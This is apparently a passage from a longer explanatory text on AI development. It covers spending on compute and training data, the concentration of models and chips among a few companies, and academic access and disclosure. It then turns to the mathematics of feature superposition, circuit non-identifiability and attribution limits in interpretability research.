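The largest figures in the news are for capital spending, which pays for buildings and equipment that last for years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the year's total would pay for about 19 of them.

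Most of this money does not train frontier models. The companies' totals cover everything they build, including machines for search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, and those developers use part of their share to serve users. Adding Anthropic's compute bill to the total would also count some machines twice, because Amazon and Google record their chip purchases as capital spending and Anthropic then pays rent to use those chips.

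Developers often pay for training long before or after it happens. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and several of its contracts require minimum payments even if it doesn't use the chips. Tom's Hardware puts the total for the deals named in Anthropic's filing at about $800 billion over the years to 2036. A developer at this scale has to commit to a budget before it knows which models it will train.

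### Paying for data

Developers have copied most of their training text from public websites for free. A site's owner can object in a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs, called crawlers, should not copy. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues showing that a growing number of sites use this file to refuse the crawlers of major AI developers. It also cites evidence that crawlers routinely ignore such requests. A developer that respects a site's refusal must do without the text or pay for it.

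Some owners now sell access. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing agreements with publishers such as Wiley, Vox Media and *The Atlantic*, and with platforms such as Reddit and Shutterstock. Most people whose writing ends up in training sets still receive nothing. Developers can legally avoid paying by using text that is out of copyright or that its authors have released for reuse. Collections of such text contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words, but they cover different subjects from the ordinary web.

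Copying data without permission can also cost money later. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors a reported $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated copies of their books. That is about a fifth of what the company spent on compute that year. The payment was for past copying, so it does not show what a licence for the same books would have cost.

Developers also pay people to produce data that the web does not contain, such as expert answers, ratings of model outputs, and the tasks and scoring programs for reinforcement learning. Kandpal and Raffel cite pay of roughly $1 to $50 an hour for all kinds of annotation work as of 2023. At $50 an hour, 100,000 tasks that each take an expert one hour to write would cost $5 million, almost as much as the quoted cost of training DeepSeek-V3. This work becomes more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

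Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to rewrite the training text that developers got for free. They assumed that people write 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A trillion words would then cost about $2.1 billion. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would generally have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, whose text would have cost about $34 billion if training cost $5.6 million. At these wages, paying for the text would take more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers they examined, and more than the full annual revenue of three of them.

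The assumed wage and writing speed are meant to keep the estimate low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Other assumptions push the estimate up. It prices carelessly written web text at the same rate as a textbook, and it charges one developer the full cost of writing. A writer can license the same text to many developers and sell it to readers, so the market price of a licence could be far below the cost of producing the text.

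A developer that paid writers by the word would also buy less text, because repeated text is almost as useful for training as new text for the first few passes. Buying a quarter of the text and training on it four times would cut the payment to writers by three quarters and increase the model's loss only slightly.

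## Who can build large networks and who can inspect them

### Who makes the best-known models

Companies make nearly all of the best-known deep networks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies built 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies and universities together built five, and academia built one without a company. The report lists the remaining two under "other" and does not count governments separately. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Universities contributed somewhat more than the single academic model suggests, since Tsinghua University alone helped build four notable models.

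Epoch AI selects the models for this count by hand. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists the criteria: state-of-the-art performance, many citations, wide use, historical importance or a large training cost. The last criterion favours companies, because few universities could pay for such a run. The selection also leaves out many large models. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a sixth of Chinchilla's training compute, but only 156 of them counted as notable. The 92% share for companies therefore describes prominent models, and the count might omit a university group that trained hundreds of small networks to study how they learn.

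### Who has the chips, and where

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. Epoch AI starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres. The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI thinks smuggling is unlikely to close much of the gap.

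AI developers often train on chips they don't own, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) so estimates how much computing capacity the leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Together they used about a third of the AI Index's world total of 17.1 million. The order at the top is uncertain, since the 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

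The location of the chips is a separate question, because a company can build data centres abroad. For *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counted the cloud regions, or clusters of connected data centres, of nine large providers with about 70% of the market, and noted which regions offered AI chips. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 regions did, across 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had hardware suitable for training, and the other nine had only hardware for running finished models. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), calls countries that host no public cloud AI chips "Compute Deserts".

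The newer study doesn't support The Decoder's conclusion that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power needed to train modern models. Researchers in a country without the necessary chips can rent them over the internet if they have the money and permission. The study's method also leaves out government supercomputers and private clusters. It records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* points out, so a region with a few hundred GPUs counts as much as one with a hundred thousand.

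Hosting a data centre also does not give a country control over it. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between where the chips are located, which country the data centre's owner comes from, and which country the chip's designer comes from. They found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres that were both on their own territory and owned by a domestic company. Even these countries depend on Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

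### What university researchers have

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked academics what hardware they could use for one experiment. They advertised the survey in April 2024 on Twitter, in academic Slack channels and by word of mouth, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions replied, about 60% of them PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent cloud capacity. Only 10% reported access to H100s, then the newest type of GPU.

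The survey's fifty respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. Researchers who were short of GPUs may have been keener to answer, and the survey could not reach anyone outside these online circles. National programmes can also change how much compute a whole country's universities have. One respondent mentioned a Swiss initiative that would give the country's universities 10,000 H100s to share, though OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was still about 170 times as large.

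Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps on different machines and used the results to estimate how long full training runs would take academics. On four A100s, a common data-centre GPU, a language model with 1 billion parameters would take 18 days and one with 6.9 billion would take 170. Someone with four GPUs can therefore train a small language model from scratch, but only 17% of survey respondents did this even for models below 1 billion parameters.

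### The argument that cost concentrates power

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology companies and the world's top 50 universities had increased their participation in major AI conferences since deep learning's rise in 2012. They called the gap in access to computing power between large firms and other universities the "compute divide". Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies' models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones by 2021. According to Ahmed's figures in a Financial Times article, quoted in Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, companies made 11% of the biggest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

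If only a few companies can afford the largest models, they decide which questions researchers can study at that scale. Outsiders cannot retrain a model with one thing changed, so they must largely trust the developer's account of why it works. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that this could reduce scrutiny of influential models. Brookings, a Washington think tank, adds the harms of monopoly, including higher costs for customers and less competition in research.

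Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the harm weaker scrutiny can do. In 2021 OpenAI published CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Researchers first credited its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for telling the right caption from wrong ones. Controlled experiments published in 2023 showed that the objective contributed less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think the field settled on this approach too early because so few groups could run such experiments.

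There is stronger evidence that the shift happened than that cost caused it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* shows that as the compute gap grew, fewer purely academic teams did compute-intensive research, especially on large general-purpose models, but companies were also gathering more data and hiring researchers during those years. Ahmed told the Financial Times that academics had abandoned some lines of research because they lacked "the compute or the engineering talent" to compete. If engineers are scarcer than compute, giving academics free GPUs would help less than the compute gap suggests.

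### Last year's model and this year's

The price of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, which counts against the idea that cost keeps everyone else out. Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues could reproduce the run on four A100s in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Much of the saving came from software, since the same four GPUs would have needed 41 days with default settings.

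Better data can also replace some of the computation. Stanford HAI's example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers removed duplicates and selected text for quality. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters, but Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks. That description is generous for at least one of them, the school mathematics competition AIME 2025, where Stanford HAI's chart shows 78.1% for Olmo 3 and 92.7% for Grok 4.

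Later developers can save more by distillation, training on a stronger model's outputs. People who only want to use a capable model don't need to train one if a developer publishes the weights. Both routes depend on someone else having paid to train the original, so neither lets a newcomer be the first to build the next model.

A latecomer saves more on compute the longer it waits. Epoch AI assumes in its projections that the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer four months behind the largest run needs about 60% as much compute as the leader, which still requires a very large cluster, and a developer a year behind needs 22%. These percentages exclude savings from better methods.

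The number of models above a fixed level of training compute rises much faster than the number near the frontier. The first model Epoch AI knew to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. But it expected only about 11 models in 2030 to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, which would use a cluster costing about $200 billion. The projection extends trends up to early 2025 and could easily be off by a factor of two. Under its assumptions, many developers will be able to use as much compute as today's leading models required within a few years, but the newest models will still come from a small group. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

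### What each kind of study needs

Researchers who want to inspect a model do not always need to own one. The access they need depends on the question.

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Does the model rate a job application differently when only the name changes? | An interface for sending inputs and reading outputs |
| Which features does a layer represent, and does changing one alter the output? | The weights |
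| Did the model see the questions in a test during training? | The training data |
| Would it have learned the same thing from different text? | The training data, the training code and enough compute to train again |

Interfaces suit studies of behaviour, but a company can replace the model behind an interface at any time, and other researchers then cannot repeat the experiment. A downloaded copy stays the same and lets researchers record and change activations, which most of the methods in the following sections require. Studying how data shaped a model is harder, because the weights do not come with a list of its training data.

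Developers rarely release everything in the table. Stanford HAI reports that the most common form of release in 2025 was an application programming interface (API), used for 45 of the 95 notable models. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and published it under an open-source licence for four. Even an outsider with a large budget therefore could not repeat most of these training runs exactly.

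### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much developers tell the public about their foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Its 100 indicators range from the resources that go into a model to its effects after release. Thirty-four concern the resources, including whether a developer discloses the five main sources of each type of training data. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Six of those 13, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, had not submitted a report, so Wan and colleagues collected the information themselves.

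The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any year of the index, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and components. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good test score comes from memorised answers.

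The 17-point fall in the average score overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), explains that the team raised the standard for several indicators, added new ones and scored four companies for the first time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so this probably lowered the average.

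However, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, a change that a stricter scoring rule cannot explain.

A company that publishes its models' weights may still disclose little else. Among companies that do publish weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Even a company that scored 100 would have removed only secrecy, one of Burrell's three sources of opacity.

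### What it costs to look inside

Researchers with the weights of a large model still need hardware to run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills the memory of 25 A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. These would cost $475,000 at the 2024 price that Khandelwal and colleagues give. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the number of GPUs needed but slightly changes the network under study. The GPUs must also work together across several machines, and 41% of the survey's respondents had no support for that in their institution's cluster.

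Analysis adds further costs. One common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and 40 layers, each of which outputs 4,000 numbers per token. Saving those numbers for a billion tokens, at two bytes each, takes 320 terabytes, while the text itself takes up only a few gigabytes. An autoencoder with 100,000 directions has 800 million weights, because each direction needs 4,000 weights to detect it and another 4,000 to write it back. At six operations per weight for each token, training one autoencoder for every layer takes

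$$40 \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^{8}) \times 10^{9} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Four A100s running at a third of their top speed could do this in about six days, including the time to run the original model. A typical respondent to the survey would have enough computing power for this, but not enough storage. But researchers often want autoencoders of several sizes, trained at several points within each layer. Training ten per layer would take 54 days on the same machines and use about 16% of the compute needed to train the model itself on 20 tokens per parameter. A longer list of features also requires more compute, so searching for rarer features does too.

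Google DeepMind has published trained autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma models, as Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in 2025. A university group can use them to study these models without training its own autoencoders. Outsiders cannot train autoencoders for a closed model because they don't have access to its activations.

Money and access might not be the main obstacles to better explanations. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 57% of respondents already used GPUs for model analysis, but the survey had no question about whether a lack of hardware had limited what they found. Measuring the effect of wider access would require giving weights or GPUs to some research groups and not to others, then comparing their explanations. This would also require a reliable way to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

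## Mathematical limits on recovering features

A researcher who has a network's weights and plenty of hardware must still recover its features from its activations. There are mathematical limits on how many features a layer can hold in readable form, on when the activations determine a single set of features, and on how quickly a computer could find that set. Each limit rests on assumptions that a trained network may not meet.

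### Three features in two dimensions

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. The features' directions must overlap, meaning they are not perpendicular, and a single decoder (a procedure that turns activations back into feature strengths) must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Polysemantic neurons alone do not meet this definition. In the earlier example, each neuron responded to both "curve" and "fur", but the directions of those two features were perpendicular.

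A layer with two neurons can hold three features in superposition if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The negative numbers are interference from the overlaps, and setting them to zero gives the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are (0.5, 0.5, −1). Setting the negative number to zero gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so both features appear at half their true strength. If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when nothing is active.

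Such errors are rare if the features are rare. If each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 3% of inputs activate at least one feature, and only about 1% of those inputs activate two or more.

Shi and colleagues calculate how much a network gains by sharing a dimension in an even smaller case, where two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Suppose each feature is active on 1% of inputs, always with strength 1. Storing one feature and always guessing zero for the other gives an average squared error of 0.01. Storing both and applying the cut-off causes errors only when both are active, which lowers the average to 0.0002. Small trained networks do arrange features in opposite pairs and triangles like these. The cut-off is essential because a linear readout of the opposite pair explains only half of each feature's variance, however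 rare the features are.

### How wide a layer must be

In a layer with many features, several are usually active at once. If 10,000 features were each active on 1% of inputs, about 100 would be active at a time. Theorists therefore study how many neurons *n* a layer needs to hold *m* features when up to *k* of them are active together.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answered this for a decoder that is a single linear map, which reads each feature by projecting the activations onto a fixed direction. The case matters because a layer starts by computing weighted sums, so it can use a linearly readable feature in one step. Each reading is the feature's true strength plus interference from the other active features. If no overlap is larger than *ε*/*k*, then *k* features with strengths between −1 and 1 cannot shift a reading by more than *ε*.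 Random directions in *n* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*n*, so *n* has to be around *k*²/*ε*². With 10 active features and an allowed error of 0.1, that is 10,000 neurons. Keeping every pair of the *m* features within the limit adds a logarithm, so up to a constant factor the sufficient width is

$$n_{\text{linear}} \sim \frac{k^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log m$$

Under this formula, going from a million to a billion features increases the width by only half, whereas doubling the number of features active at once quadruples it.

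Garg and colleagues also proved that no arrangement of directions does much better. Any single linear map needs a width of at least about (*k*²/log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*), provided that *ε* is below one half, *m* is large and *k* grows no faster than log *m*. In a narrower layer, some reading direction overlaps with at least *k* other features that all push the reading the same way, so an input that activates those features produces a large error. Adding a cut-off barely helps, because interference from many features can add up to the size of a real signal.

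A decoder that does more computation per input needs far less width. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. For each input, the decoder searches for the strengths with the smallest total size that reproduce the activations exactly. In the triangle example, the activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from strengths of (1, 1, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) or (2, 2, 1), because adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activations unchanged. If strengths cannot be negative, (1, 1, 0) has the smallest total, so the decoder finds the right answer, which the cut-off missed.

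For this kind of sparse optimisation, Shi and colleagues give a sufficient width proportional to

$$n_{\text{sparse}} \sim k\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

Doubling the number of active features now slightly less than doubles the required width. The guarantee of exact recovery covers every combination of up to *k* features, but it requires the directions to satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which roughly means that the directions in any small group are almost perpendicular to one another. Suitably chosen random directions meet this condition with high probability. Spreading directions evenly is not enough. The triangle's three directions are as far apart as a plane allows, but no decoder can tell whether all three features are equally active or none are.

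A network might use such a decoder itself. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can carry out such iterative decoding. If trained models do this, they could pack features too densely for a linear map or a standard sparse autoencoder to recover. Failing to recover a feature with a linear map would then be weak evidence that the feature is absent.

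### When nobody knows the directions

These decoders all start from a list of feature directions, so a researcher only has to work out the features' strengths. Overlap causes no interference if the directions are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as features. To adapt an example from Garg and colleagues, suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so it recovers the strength of "cat" exactly. But choosing that projection requires knowing the direction of "happy".

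Features are also easier to recover when a researcher can name them in advance, because the researcher can collect texts with and without a given feature and fit a direction that separates them. For most of what a network represents, however, researchers have no list of feature directions and no labels. They have to estimate the directions and the features' strengths together, and different lists of directions can fit the same activations.

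Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) on three inputs. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) explain all three if both are active on the last input. Three features, one per input, explain them equally well. The activations do not determine whether the last input combines two concepts or contains a third.

Preferring a shorter list would favour two features, while preferring fewer active features per input would favour three. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) investigates when a dictionary of features is unique even though both its size and the length of its descriptions can vary. It illustrates one theorem with ordinary words. Under certain conditions, any dictionary that has one word fewer but still describes every situation perfectly must use twice as many words for some situation. In the example, dropping the third feature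 raises the number needed for the last input from one to two.

Shi and colleagues review proofs that a method can find the true directions. Each proof assumes something about how the activations arise, or assumes that the researcher can choose inputs and observe the results. Shi and colleagues also cite an analysis in which even the best sparse autoencoders recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Reconstructing the activations accurately is therefore not enough to show that a method has found the network's own features.

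### Explanations that fit equally well

Explanations of whole computations have the same problem. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data fit several values of it equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to a tiny network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons.

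The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit. They deleted everything outside each circuit and checked whether the circuit alone still computed XOR, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that matched their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit. XOR allows this variety because "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" give the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

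Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between runs and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

Altogether they found more than 45,000 explanations. This number overstates the disagreement, because it counts the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. But two different algorithms passed the swapping test, so there is ambiguity about which algorithm the network uses as well as which neurons carry it out.

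The problem also got worse in larger networks. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. Preferring simpler circuits still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for some purposes. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network's outputs can use any explanation that lets them do so, but such an explanation isn't necessarily enough for someone who wants to know which of two procedures the network follows.

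Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens when researchers can translate between a network and an algorithm in any way they like. In a swapping test, a mathematical map picks out the part of the activations that is supposed to hold the algorithm's intermediate value. Sutter and colleagues proved that if there is no restriction on the map, some map makes any network pass the test for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof has five assumptions:

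- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the layers
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption, that every input produces distinct activations, gives the map much of its flexibility. Under this assumption, the map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and supplies whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

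Their experiments also included networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. Language models had to complete sentences such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracked the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex non-linear map, even models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of the swaps. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

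The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In another experiment, an algorithm that copied its first input stayed near 50% with every map, apparently because the maps were not powerful enough. Allowing only linear maps keeps the test from becoming trivial but would miss any information that a network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between linear and unrestricted maps.

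### The difficulty of finding a circuit

Even if researchers agreed on what makes a circuit the best one, finding it could take too long. A network with 50 parts has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ subsets, and a computer testing a million of them a second would need about 36 years. The number of subsets alone does not make the problem hard, because a clever algorithm might skip most of them.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham investigated whether such shortcuts exist. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable for plain multilayer networks. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no algorithm for these versions can be both correct and fast on every network as networks grow. Many versions remain hard even when an approximate answer is enough, although some more modest questions about circuits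 have efficient algorithms.

According to Méloux and colleagues, practical methods avoid the full search by deciding component by component what belongs in the circuit. This can fail when components are redundant. Suppose two neurons respond to the same feature and the output is 1 if either is active. Removing one neuron does not change the output, so a method that tests them separately would discard both, and the resulting circuit would not work. Testing pairs would catch this mistake, but not if there were a third copy of the neuron.

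### Scores for individual inputs

Attribution methods score how much each input, such as a pixel in a picture or an entry on a loan application, contributes to a network's output, without trying to explain its internal workings. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including the widely used SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline input. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The theorem also requires the set of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

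Completeness alone causes the problem when there is only one input. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 3. Model A outputs whatever it receives. Model B's output rises by 2 per unit until the input reaches 2, then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 3 at the actual input, so any complete method must give the input a score of 3 in both. But raising the input a little would increase A's output and decrease B's, so a loan applicant could not use the score to decide whether to raise or lower that number. Running the models on 3.1 would show the difference, since A gives 3.1 and B gives 2.9. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise found that repeatedly running the model can outperform more complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task.

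Despite the theorem, the scores can still be useful for some models. For example, if the applicant knew that the output never falls as the input rises, they could rule out model B, and a positive score would indicate the right direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a related limit on ranking inputs by importance. It applies when inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models differ in which ones they rely on more. For example, if an applicant's income is entered in both pounds and pence, one model may rely on the first entry and another on the second, yet both make identical predictions. Using the same ranking for both models must misdescribe one of them, unless the ranking leaves the two entries unordered.

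### Worst cases and trained networks

If superposition is rare in trained networks, as some researchers argue, the width bounds matter less. Even where it is common, features may be easier to recover from trained networks than from the worst cases in the proofs. The *k*² in the linear bound comes from requiring one readout to work for every combination of features, including those whose interference all has the same sign. When directions are random, positive and negative interference mostly cancel, so the total interference grows with √*k* rather than *k*. Vompa proved that a width proportional to *k* log *m* is then enough with high probability.

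The difference can be large. If 100 of a million features are active with strength 1 and there is no other noise, then by Vompa's bound about 15,300 neurons are enough to keep every reading within 0.5 of its true value with 99% probability. The simple way to guarantee that accuracy for every combination of 100 active features is to keep all overlaps below 0.005. By a formula in Shi and colleagues' survey, that would take at least 38,000 neurons, even with the best arrangement of directions.

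Vompa's result assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features occur together. In real networks, features that often coincide, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This helps decoding on ordinary text but can cause errors on unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July". A guarantee for typical inputs is therefore least useful to someone looking for rare behaviour.

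The ambiguity results also come mostly from tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Similarly, the proofs that circuit search is intractable in general don't rule out that it can be easy for a particular network.

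Some researchers are trying to prove guarantees that would cover the networks people use in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), Greenspan, Berman and colleagues propose borrowing from renormalisation, which physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts its large-scale behaviour. An explanation of a network would similarly leave out fine detail, and a proof would bound how much the omitted detail could affect the behaviour of interest.

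The proposal is a research agenda, and its first difficulty is deciding what counts as fine detail. Physicists can use distance or energy as a scale, but a network has no obvious equivalent. One candidate is the size of a sparse autoencoder, since enlarging it can split a broad "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues doubt that a single setting such as this will be the right scale, and expect researchers to have to discover the scale from the networks themselves.

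## Small networks whose workings are known

Researchers can rarely check an explanation of a large network, because nobody knows the right answer. They can check one if the network is small enough to work through in full, or if they made the training data and know which features it contains. A single wrong explanation of such a network proves that a method can fail, while a right one shows only that the method passed an easy test. Neither result shows how often the method would fail on a network with billions of weights.

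### Planting features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the standard example to find out whether networks really use superposition. Their data consist of made-up features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list of strengths, *x*, into a shorter list of activations, *h*, and then restore it:

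$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

*W* is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, weighted by how important the researchers choose to make each feature. Since they know which feature each column represents, they can read the directions from *W*.

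With five features and two activations, what the network stored depended on how often the features were zero. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Versions without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions.

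In a regular pentagon, each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two directions by −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81, and ReLU removes the negative ones. Making every direction about 1.2 long and subtracting 0.45 from each reading would also remove the 0.31s, but a feature of strength 0.5 would then give a reading of only 0.28. The trained networks subtracted a small amount, which left part of the unwanted positive readings but distorted weak features less.

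Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 activations, and calculated what share of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

*W*ᵢ is the feature's direction and *Ŵ*ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself has a share of 1, and two features that point in opposite directions have 1/2 each. The shares clustered at fractions that correspond to particular shapes, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon.

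Real features are neither equally common nor independent. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network dropped it and stored the other four as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. Features tended to get perpendicular directions if they always occurred together and opposite directions if they never did. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat shapes are partly specific to their set-up, and say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

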